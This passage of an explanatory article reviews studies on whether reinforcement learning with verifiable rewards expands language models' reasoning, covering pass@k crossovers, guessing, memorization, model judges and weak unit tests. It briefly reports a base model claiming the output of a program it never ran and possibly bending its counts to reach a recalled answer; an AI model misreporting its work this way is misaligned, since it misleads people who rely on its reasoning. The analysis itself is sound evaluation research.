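Over the whole run, pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, a net loss of just over 40 problems. Yue and colleagues emphasise this trade-off, in which training makes the model more reliable but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

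Most of the gain in pass@1 came before most of the loss in pass@256, though. By step 150, pass@1 had made more than four fifths of its total gain, while pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8 points, or six or seven problems out of 821. On MATH500, pass@256 had risen from 96.2% to 97.2%. The tables have no error bars, and differences this small could be noise. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the test problems gained just 3.2 points and pass@256 lost 4.4.

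In those later steps the model was also repeating problems it had already seen many times. Each step used 256 of the 2,000 training problems, so the model had been through the full set roughly 19 times by step 150 and 58 times by step 450. Between those steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems, five times as much as on the test problems. That looks like overfitting, in which a model learns the particulars of its training set more than anything it can use elsewhere. Stopping this run at step 150 would have given most of the benefit with almost no measurable loss of coverage.

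Overfitting doesn't fully explain the decline, because pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%, a net loss of nearly 60 problems.

### Algorithms and training settings

Yue and colleagues ran the same experiment with five other algorithms to test whether GRPO caused the result. The six differ mainly in how they calculate whether an attempt did better than expected. RLOO, for example, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others, while ReMax compares it with the reward of the response the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. The "gap" below is the sampling efficiency gap (base pass@256 minus trained pass@1) on the Omni-MATH test problems.

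| Algorithm | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | Gap | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 | 96.4 |

The text of Yue and colleagues' paper puts the gap between 42.6 and 43.9 points, a narrower range than in their table, but no algorithm got it below 40 in either. They conclude that the algorithms perform similarly and that all of them are far from making the model reliable on the problems the base model can sometimes solve. DAPO had the highest pass@1 on the training problems, but it needed three to six times as many attempts per batch.

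The pass@256 results fit the paper's main message less well. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six trained models scored at least as high as the base model, and on MATH500 all six scored higher. GRPO's row matches its scores at step 150, so the comparison probably shows all six models before the later decline. GRPO's gap improved during that decline, from 44.0 points at step 150 to 40.8 at step 450.

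Yue and colleagues then varied three settings. The first was the number of attempts per problem during training. Raising it from 8 to 32 should give the model more chances to find rare solutions, and pass@128 did improve slightly, though the base model still overtook it as k increased. But this run took so much compute that they stopped it after 220 steps. Since coverage fell with longer training in the main run, the early stop may account for some of the improvement.

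Next, they added a KL penalty, which their other runs had left out. It penalizes drifting away from the starting model, so it should help preserve that model's coverage. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. They tried only one penalty strength, so this is weak evidence about KL penalties in general, but it is some evidence against the idea that staying close to the starting model is enough to preserve coverage.

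The third test, which involved no further training, checked whether lower entropy explains the RL-trained model's smaller coverage. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning usually lowers it, and a low-entropy model tends to repeat itself, so extra attempts add less. At temperature 0.6 on AMC23, the base model's entropy was 0.47 and the RL-trained model's was 0.22. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature to 0.9, which brought its entropy up to about the base model's level. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Lost variety therefore explains part of the difference in coverage, at least to the extent that a higher temperature restores that variety.

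### Which problems each model solved

Two models with the same pass@k can solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the 7B SimpleRLZoo model and its base model solved. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

On MATH500, with 128 attempts per problem, both models solved 92.4% of the problems and neither solved 3.0%. Only the base model solved another 3.6% (18 problems), and only the RL-trained model solved 1.0% (5 problems). When Yue and colleagues gave the base model 1,024 attempts at those five, it solved them all. They don't report giving the RL-trained model 1,024 attempts at the 18 problems it missed. It may still solve some of those, and the four AIME24 problems it missed, once in several hundred attempts. Even zero successes in 1,024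 attempts is compatible with a success probability of up to about 0.3% per attempt.

For code, Yue and colleagues list the solved problems in a stretch of about fifty from LiveCodeBench. The instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20. They had 19 in common, so the starting model alone solved four and the RL-trained model alone solved one, number 430 in the list. On the project's website, Yue and colleagues write that if the base model can't solve a problem, the RL-trained model can't either. In their NeurIPS slides, they say that "very few" problems are solvable only after training, which fits the lists better.

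More attempts can often remove such exceptions. NVIDIA reported that its RL-trained model AceReason-Nemotron solved four AIME24 problems that its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had failed in 64 attempts. The starting model was a distilled model, not a base model. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from it, and it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. It could solve that last problem only in the sense that its chance wasn't zero. If its success probability is around 1 in 5,000, it had roughly a 1% chance of solving the problem in the original 64 attempts. The RL-trained model solved it within 64, which suggests that training had made a solution many times more likely, though one success is thin evidence.

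### Why low perplexity does not show that the solutions were already there

The experiments so far measured which problems each model solved within a fixed number of attempts. Yue and colleagues go further and claim that all the reasoning paths of the RL-trained model are already present in the base model. The overlap lists can't establish this, since two models may solve the same problem in different ways. The direct evidence is a test based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. If the model gives the $T$ tokens of a response the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_T$, each one worked out from the problem and the tokens already written, the perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean:

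$$\frac{1}{(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T)^{1/T}}$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the probabilities the model gave to the tokens had a geometric mean of one half. A lower perplexity means that the text was easier for the model to predict.

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random and generated 16 responses to each from both the base model and the RL-trained model. They then calculated the base model's perplexity on each response, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The perplexities of the RL-trained model's responses were similar to those in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the base model predicted them at least as well as it predicted many of its own. In a follow-up on ten problems, with 32 responses per problem at each of three stages of training, the base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's responses fell as training went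 on. They take this as a sign of sharpening, since training was shifting the model's output towards text to which the base model already assigned high probability.

Two problems is a very small sample, but even with a larger one, perplexity could hide a step that the base model almost never takes. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in a long solution are routine algebra and connecting words. Suppose a 1,000-token response has a perplexity of 1.2, and one token begins the key idea, such as an unusual substitution. If the base model gives that token a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to about 1.22. The later tokens remain easy to predict because each is scored with the key idea already in the text. Yet if every correct solution depends on that idea, the base model will find one in at most about a millionth of its attempts at temperature 1. With the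 study's top-p setting, it would almost certainly never find one, because the sampler would discard the token.

The test also covers responses in general, and Yue and colleagues don't describe separating correct ones from wrong ones. Confident, conventional mathematics has low perplexity whether or not it reaches the right answer. A more informative test would take correct solutions to problems the base model almost never solves and look for individual steps that the model considers very improbable.

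We would expect the perplexity result if RLVR only sharpened the base model, but also if training had added a few decisive steps to otherwise familiar text. Wen and colleagues therefore treat it as a hypothesis that all reasoning paths are present in the base model.

Yue and colleagues state their conclusion with varying confidence. In the summary on their website, they write that the results prove that RLVR improves sampling efficiency and not reasoning capacity. Further down the same page, they answer "No" when asked whether they claim that reinforcement learning can't take reasoning beyond the base model, and say that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. The NeurIPS 2025 award committee, which made the paper a runner-up for best paper, adopted the stronger claim, praising the paper for showing that RLVR works within the base model's distribution and doesn't expand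 its reasoning capacity.

Yue and colleagues begin their explanation of the results with the size of the search space, which they put at around $10^{768}$ for Go and $10^{10,000}$ for a language model. A program can learn Go from scratch, but a language model needs pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding. Most responses far from what it learned in pretraining are nonsense and receive no reward, so reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what the base model already tends to write.

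How much this limits RLVR depends on how rare the unfamiliar solutions are. On their website, Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might find a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000 if it had millions of attempts, but almost certainly not one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Their own 450-step run made about 920,000 attempts, or about 460 per training problem. A problem with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt would have had less than a 5% chance of being solved during the run, unless practice on other problems had first made it easier.

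## Correct answers that do not show correct reasoning

An attempt can pass without solving the problem, though every comparison so far has counted a passed attempt as a solved problem. The model may guess the answer, recall it from a copy of the benchmark in its pretraining data, or write something wrong that the verifier fails to catch. Rare passes of this kind barely affect the score with one attempt per problem, but with 1,024 attempts, a single one is enough to count the problem as solved. They therefore matter most in the part of the curve where base models overtake RL-trained ones.

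### What guessing alone can achieve

Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999. A program that ignored the question and picked one of these 1,000 integers at random would have this chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts:

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1024} \approx 0.64$$

A model that guesses at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a 30-problem exam, it would "solve" about 19 problems on average. The RL-trained 7B model in the comparison by Yue and colleagues also solved about 19 AIME24 problems. With 128 attempts, the guessing model's chance per problem falls to 12%, so it would solve between three and four problems on average.

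A language model's guesses cluster around numbers that look plausible for the problem, so a correct guess can be more or less likely than one in a thousand. Guessing also favours whichever model gives more varied answers. Suppose neither model can solve a certain problem. An RL-trained model that always gives the same wrong answer will score zero however many attempts it gets, while a base model whose guesses are spread over the whole range will probably give the right answer within 1,024 attempts. With enough problems like this, the curves could cross even though neither model can solve them.

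A correct answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning when there are fewer possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on probability problems from a benchmark called OMEGA, where the correct answers in the test set take only 30 different values. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 1 by 8,192 attempts. A program that guessed at random among the 30 values would have a 97% chance of solving each problem within 100 attempts, so the perfect score is no evidence of skill at probability.

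### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues propose to judge models by Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least $\tau$. Pass@k is a weighted average of it, as described earlier, because for one problem with success probability $p$,

$$1-(1-p)^k = \int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau$$

Averaging both sides over all problems gives the earlier formula. Its weights, $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$, are the density of a Beta(1, $k$) distribution, whose mean is $1/(k+1)$. At $k=1{,}024$, the mean threshold is about 0.1%, and 64% of the weight falls on thresholds of 0.1% or lower. A uniform guesser on AIME meets all of those thresholds, so its pass@1,024 is 64%.

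Setting $\tau$ well above the guessing rate removes lucky guesses. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several RL methods and tested it on problems that differed from the training problems. The OMEGA figures below are averages over five tasks. The integration figures are for models trained on two algebra tasks and tested on problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems. KL-Cov restrains updates on selected tokens so that the model's outputs stay more varied. All scores are percentages.

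| Model | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | Integration: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| PPO | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |

On OMEGA, the starting model solved about 15% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four fifths. The ranking of the training methods also depends on the threshold. On integration, GRPO leads at one fifth and KL-Cov leads at four fifths.

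On the harder version of the probability task, the starting model overtook the RL-trained models at large $k$. It also did well on Cover@τ at thresholds below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by the 2.5% threshold. Its advantage at large $k$ therefore came from problems it solved at most a few times in a hundred attempts. Cover@τ can't show whether those successes were luck or rare skill, and a threshold of 20% would also exclude a valid proof that the model finds one time in ten. The dispute about base models is mostly over rare successes, whereas Cover@τ measures how many problems a model solves dependably.

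Cover@τ also uses only the final answer, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge. A model that reaches the right answer by the same flawed argument every time gets full credit at any threshold.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is otherwise calculated like pass@k.

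Reading tens of thousands of solutions by hand would take too long, so the researchers used another language model as the judge. They chose DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model that specializes in mathematical reasoning, and prompted it to check for calculation errors, invalid logic, misused concepts and missing steps, then answer yes or no on whether the reasoning was correct. It judged each chain of thought three times, and the verdicts were combined under three voting rules. "Any-correct" accepts the reasoning if at least one verdict is yes, "majority-correct" requires at least two, and "all-correct" requires all three.

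Requiring more yes votes from the judge lets through fewer flawed solutions but also rejects more sound ones. If the judge wrongly accepts flawed reasoning 10% of the time and its three verdicts are independent, a flawed solution passes 27% of the time under any-correct, 2.8% under majority-correct and 0.1% under all-correct. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a model that misses an error once may well miss it again.

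Wen and colleagues mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RLVR. The base model rapidly caught up on final answers as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had also reported. But the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead in judged reasoning on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

They repeated the judging with two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were stricter but showed the same gap. Their problem-by-problem counts for gpt-oss-120b, under the majority rule, give these totals out of 30 problems per exam:

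| After 1,024 attempts per problem | AIME 2024, base | AIME 2024, RL-trained | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | 26 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| At least one with accepted reasoning | 15 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| At least ten with accepted reasoning | 10 | 20 | 7 | 16 |

By these counts, the base model answered almost as many problems correctly as the RL-trained model. On four problems across the two exams, only the base model reached the correct answer. It got three of them right exactly once in 1,024 attempts and the fourth 13 times, and the judge accepted none of the reasoning. On every problem where the judge accepted some of the base model's reasoning, it also accepted some of the RL-trained model's.

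Luck is a good explanation for many of the base model's rarest successes. On nine of the 60 problems, the model got the right answer exactly once, and the judge rejected its reasoning all nine times. Guessing uniformly at random would produce, on average, about one correct answer per problem over 1,024 attempts.

Some of the rejected solutions are plainly guesses. For a geometry problem about a tetrahedron, the base model wrote down a few formulas, skipped the calculation and gave the correct answer, 104. For another problem, it wrote a Python program that it could not run, then reported the program's output as 259, which was also correct. Other solutions contain an argument with a false step. One problem asked about every rhombus that meets certain conditions, and the model assumed that the rhombus was a square but still got the right answer, 480. The judge rejected all 18 attempts that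 reached this answer.

Correct answers from flawed reasoning also appeared after training. On the last problem of the first AIME 2024 exam, the RL-trained model gave the right answer in 1,010 of 1,024 attempts, but the judge accepted the reasoning in only 48. Cover@τ would count this problem as solved even at a threshold of 0.98. Some of the other 962 attempts may have been essentially right, because the judge was told to treat a missing justification as an error. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that correct answers with flawed reasoning become more common on harder benchmarks, and that methods based on sampling more solutions don't eliminate them.

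RLVR rewards only the final answer, so an unsound attempt that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Wen and colleagues argue that RLVR should still improve reasoning, because sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often. Suppose a tenth of the attempts at a problem are sound, and that sound attempts are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 5%. In a large group of attempts, GRPO then gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +2.2 and unsound ones about −0.25.

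This pressure stops once nearly every attempt gets the right answer, since GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group. After 400 steps in Wen and colleagues' repeat of DAPO's training, the model answered most training problems correctly on almost every attempt. On the median problem among these, the judge still rejected the reasoning in about 30% of the attempts with correct answers.

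### Hand checks and the reliability of a model judge

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing and read some solutions themselves. On GSM8K, they took the problems that a model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, and looked for a valid chain of thought among the correct answers. They found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. On the image problems, they found one for 7 out of 8 for each model.

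For AIME24, they removed problems that seemed easy to guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem without any working, and discarded those it got right occasionally but in under 5% of tries. The base model still overtook the RL-trained one on the remaining 18 of 30 problems. Among the hardest problems each model had solved, they found valid reasoning for 5 of the base model's 6, excluding one unclear case, and 4 of the RL-trained model's 6.

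These checks make it unlikely that all of the base model's rare successes are luck. They also give no sign that the base model relied on luck more than the RL-trained model did. But the AIME samples are tiny. If the six problems were a random sample, valid reasoning on five of them would be compatible with a true rate from about 36% to nearly 100%. The GSM8K sample is larger, but grade-school problems are a weak test of whether a model can reason through olympiad-style ones.

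Applying the same cut-off to Wen and colleagues' data gives a less favourable result. Their 32B base model answered 17 AIME 2024 problems correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts, and gpt-oss-120b accepted some of the reasoning on only 7 of them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models differ in size and Wen and colleagues did not filter out guessable problems.

The two papers' standards for correct reasoning also differed. Yue and colleagues print a solution by the 7B base model as an example of a correct response. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. A human reader could reasonably accept the solution because its equation is set up correctly, but a judge following Wen and colleagues' prompt should reject it for calculation errors.

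The model judge can reject sound reasoning or accept flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues read cases where the base model had a few correct answers but no accepted reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. This helps rule out a judge that is too harsh on the base model, but it helps less in finding flawed work that the judge accepted from the RL-trained model, whose solutions are longer and have subtler mistakes. On the training problems, the median length of a solution with accepted reasoning was 2,266 tokens for the RL-trained model and 862 for the base model. The judges also agreed less on the RL-trained model's solutions. On AIME 2025, the correlation between the majority verdicts of the DeepSeek judge and gpt-oss-120b was 0.66 for the RL-trained model and 0.76 for the base model. Even strong agreement wouldn't prove that the judges were accurate, since language models can miss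 the same errors.

The number of wrongly accepted solutions also grows with the number of attempts, so CoT-Pass@K at 1,024 attempts is open to a version of the objection it was meant to answer. On one AIME 2024 problem, the RL-trained model gave 483 correct answers, and the judge accepted the reasoning for just one of them. A judge with an error rate of one in 500 could easily have accepted that one by mistake. The last row of the table above requires ten accepted attempts instead of one. On each exam, the RL-trained model meets that requirement on about twice as many problems as the base model, so a few mistaken acceptances can't explain the gap.

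Wen and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the judge. They fine-tuned the base model on solutions from each model and then tested it on AIME. Solutions from the RL-trained model raised the base model's pass@1 nearly to the RL-trained model's level, while the base model's own correct-answer solutions helped only a little. The RL-trained model's solutions were evidently more instructive. The base model might still produce some equally good ones, but too rarely to make up much of a training set.

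The human and machine checks suggest that, for this pair of 32B models on AIME, much of the base model's catching up at large $k$ comes from correct answers without sound reasoning. But on MATH-500 and AMC23, Wen and colleagues found that the base model could also produce accepted reasoning given enough attempts, and on Minerva the RL-trained model showed no improvement. There was also no clear gap at large $k$ on either AIME exam between a distilled starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and its RL-trained counterpart, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B.

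### Recall of benchmark problems

Wen and colleagues suggest that there is no gap on MATH-500 and AMC23 because the problems may be easy enough for the base model to solve, or because it may have seen them in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested the second possibility on smaller Qwen2.5 models. They gave each model only the beginning of a benchmark problem and checked whether it could reproduce the rest word for word.

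One MATH-500 problem asks for how many integers $n$ greater than 1 the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only the opening words, which mention neither $2^{24}$ nor perfect powers, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question. When the models saw the first 60% of each problem, they reproduced the remainder exactly at these rates:

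| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The completion rates fall sharply on problems published after the Qwen models, which is strong evidence of memorization. When shown only the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. When shown 80% of the text, even Llama reproduced the rest exactly for 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, presumably because competition problems often end in stock phrases. Shorter prompts are therefore a better test of memorization.

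Memorization can distort training results as well as scores. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip, and its MATH-500 accuracy still rose noticeably. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got little or no benefit from the same training. The official chat template, a standard wrapper around the question, had lowered Qwen's score before training, and much of its apparent gain only recovered that loss. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

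Both models in a pass@k comparison start with the same memorized material, so contamination doesn't automatically favour the base model. It could do so at large $k$ if the base model occasionally reproduces a memorized answer and training makes that rarer. An AIME 2024 problem about colouring an octagon may be an example. The 32B base model answered it correctly once in 1,024 attempts, and the RL-trained model never did. The base model's solution counts the valid colourings with zero to four blue corners as 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46, which add up to 115. The correct counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22, which also add up to 115. This could be a coincidence, or the model could have adjusted its counts to reach an answer it had seen.

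Yue and colleagues' filter for guessable problems doesn't account for memorized answers. They kept the AIME24 problems that the model could often answer without any working, because they thought these were probably easier. A 7B model that can often answer an AIME problem this way may well have memorized the answer.

On AIME 2025, which appeared too late to be in the training data, the base model produced accepted reasoning on 9 of 30 problems, down from 15 of 30 on AIME 2024. The RL-trained model did so on 23 problems in each exam. We would expect this pattern if recall had helped the base model on the older exam, though the two exams may also differ in difficulty.

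In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the 32B base model's lead on Minerva is hard to explain by recall or guessing. The Qwen models tested could reproduce almost none of the problems, and the answers are hard to guess. Wen and colleagues found that training made little difference on Minerva. They attribute this to a mismatch between DAPO's training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with integer answers, and Minerva, which includes a lot of physics. That mismatch would explain a lack of improvement better than it would explain a loss of coverage.

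### Tests that pass wrong programs

The other main reply to the guessing objection is that Yue and colleagues found crossings in code, where a random program has practically no chance of passing the unit tests. However, two other RL-trained code models kept their lead when Wen and colleagues tested them.

However, wrong programs aren't always random. Unit tests check a program only on selected inputs, so a program that mishandles an unusual case will pass if no test covers that case. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two of the benchmarks Yue and colleagues used, add many more tests because too many wrong programs passed the original versions. The added tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

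Even if the verifier rarely makes mistakes, it becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as the number of attempts grows. Suppose that on some problem, one attempt in 500 is a wrong program that passes every test. The chance of at least one such pass is 3% in 16 attempts, 23% in 128 and 87% in 1,024. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, had the same problem when they used pass@k to compare image generators, because their automatic checker sometimes accepted bad images. They based their claims on crossovers at moderate numbers of attempts and confirmed them with a version of pass@k designed to be immune to such errors.

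A crossover in code after a few dozen attempts is therefore more convincing than one that appears only after several hundred. Weak tests could also produce a crossover only if they favoured the base model, for example because its programs are more varied and so more likely to include a wrong one that passes. Yue and colleagues checked only mathematics and image problems by hand, so their code results depend on the quality of the tests.

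## How reinforcement learning changes the odds on each problem

When a base model's true pass@k overtakes that of its RL-trained version, training must have lowered the success probability on at least one problem. The standard theory of this kind of training predicts no such losses, so they must come from ways that real training departs from the theory.

### What the theory predicts

Take one problem, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the starting model writes response $y$. The reward $R(y)$ is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. Training with a KL penalty looks for the new distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

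$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the success probability after training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the maximum because the objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise.

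The ideal update multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, that factor is about 148. This raises a success probability of 1% to 60% and one of 0.01% to 1.5%. A response with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

This last property is the formal basis for saying that RLVR can't leave the starting model's "support", the set of responses to which it gives some probability. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that no response has a probability of exactly zero, so the rule excludes very little. In practice, the size of the probability is what matters. If training raises the chance of success on each attempt from 0.01% to 1.5%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 2.5% to 98%, and most evaluations would count the problem as newly solved.

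Wu, Xuan and colleagues also prove that the ideal update, applied to each problem separately, can't lower pass@k at any $k$. Real training differs from this ideal in at least two ways that could lower pass@k.

Real training samples only a few attempts at each problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the problems most at risk are those the starting model solves on roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. When the success rate is below about 8%, all eight attempts in a group will more likely than not fail, which gives GRPO no signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the model and may make the rare correct solution even rarer before training samples it.

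In a real run, all problems share the same parameters. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that if each problem had its own model and the updates followed the exact gradient, no success probability would ever fall. With shared parameters, training on one problem can lower the chances on another, but it can also raise them on problems that gave no training signal of their own. The theory alone therefore can't predict whether a real run gains or loses coverage.

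### Why a single sharpening curve does not fit

The simplest account of sharpening is that a problem's success probability after training, $p'$, depends only on its success probability before. A common way to write this uses log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = s\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + c$$

If the slope $s$ is above 1, training raises the success rate on problems that start above a break-even point and lowers it on those that start below. With $s=2$ and $c=3$, for example, the break-even point is 4.7%, so a problem at 20% rises to 56% and one at 1% falls to 0.2%. This would produce a crossover, and it would mean that training harms all hard problems.

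Yang tested how RL changes the odds on each problem, using 1,060 competition problems with 128 attempts at each. The RL-trained model was ProRL-1.5B, which NVIDIA trained for an unusually long time, starting from the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none.

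Luck in the attempts after training can't explain the difference. At the old success rate, the chance of 128 straight failures would be less than one in a million. But 14 successes in 128 attempts could come from a true starting rate anywhere from about 6% to 18%, so the two problems may not have started out equally hard, and a steep enough curve could explain why one success rate rose and the other fell. Yang calculated that, to produce the spread across all the problems, a single curve would need a slope of at least 5.9 somewhere, measured in probabilities. The best-fitting curve has a slope of 2.8 at its steepest. A separate test, which compares two halves of each problem's attempts, rejected a single curve in all 20 datasets Yang examined, including code problems and models from the Llama and DeepSeek families.

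Problems with the same success probability can respond differently to reinforcement learning because their wrong answers differ. Suppose two problems each have a correct answer with a probability of 10%. On the first, the wrong answers are spread over 90 possibilities at 1% each. On the second, a single wrong answer has the remaining 90%. Squaring every probability and rescaling, which sharpens both distributions, raises the correct answer to 53% on the first problem and lowers it to 1.2% on the second. Rewards for correct answers counteract the drop on the second problem, but only if training samples enough correct answers.

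This spread also undermines Zhou's simplified model, in which every problem above some threshold ends up solved and every problem below it ends up lost, because a threshold is also a single curve.

### How a small minority of problems causes the crossover

Differences between problems matter more as $k$ grows. A problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, but at 0.01% per attempt the chance is 2.5%. Suppose two problems start at 1% and training moves one to 5% and the other to 0.01%. Their average success probability per attempt rises from 1% to 2.5%, while their average chance of being solved within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 51%. This second average falls because $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises, so the problem that improves gains less than the other one loses (an effect of Jensen's inequality).

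Yang found that this is roughly what happened. When he fitted one curve to the ProRL data, the slope was 1.81, which suggests that training made hard problems harder. When he allowed problems with the same starting probability to have different probabilities after training, the slope of the average fell to 0.84, so hard problems improved on average. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was trained with RL from the same starting model, the slope fell from 1.24 to 0.96. When he replaced the fitted spread of outcomes with its average, ProRL's crossover disappeared and DeepScaleR's moved from 23 attempts to 51.

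The loss came from problems that the starting model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the RL-trained model never solved. Each RL-trained model had 33 such problems, or 3.1% of the benchmark, and newly solved only about a dozen. In the other comparisons with crossovers that Yang examined, the share of such problems was around 2%.

Yang reports that removing these problems eliminates the crossovers. This is almost true by definition, since the deficit at 128 attempts is the number of problems lost minus the number gained. The crossovers remained in a better test, which removed the same number of the hardest problems the starting model had solved, chosen without looking at the results after training.

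Some of the 33 losses are probably noise. Even if training changed nothing, a model with a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all of 128 new attempts 37% of the time. Of the 27 problems that the starting model solved exactly once, ProRL failed to solve 44% and DeepScaleR 59%, so chance could account for many of these failures. But many losses are clearly real. In an earlier ProRL evaluation with a lower token limit, Yang found 22 losses and kept sampling on those problems. After 4,352 attempts at each, 13 still had no success, so their success probabilities are probably below about 0.07%.

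The RL-trained models usually failed on these problems by repeating the same wrong answer. In the main evaluations, the most common wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems the models could still solve. In about half of the cases, it was also the starting model's most common wrong answer. The token limit doesn't explain the failures, since more than 99% of the attempts ended normally with a final answer.

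The correct answer to one problem is 179/250, but the RL-trained model gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. Yang quotes a chain of thought in which the model writes that certain corner regions overlap, which is the step that leads to the correct answer, but then expresses doubt about its reasoning and returns to the wrong answer.

Yang also had ProRL continue from the opening of a correct solution written by the starting model. With up to 128 tokens of help, ProRL never reached the right answer. With 2,048 tokens, it did so in 6 of 256 attempts, and with 4,096 tokens, in 44 of 256. A bad first step therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, because the model tends to return to the wrong answer even when given most of a correct solution.

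### Controlled runs with up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in data, training length and starting model, so Yang also trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yang trained four with GRPO for 100 updates on a pool of 8,000 problems, varying the group size and using a weaker KL penalty for one, and trained the fifth with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to 1,405 problems from the same pool.

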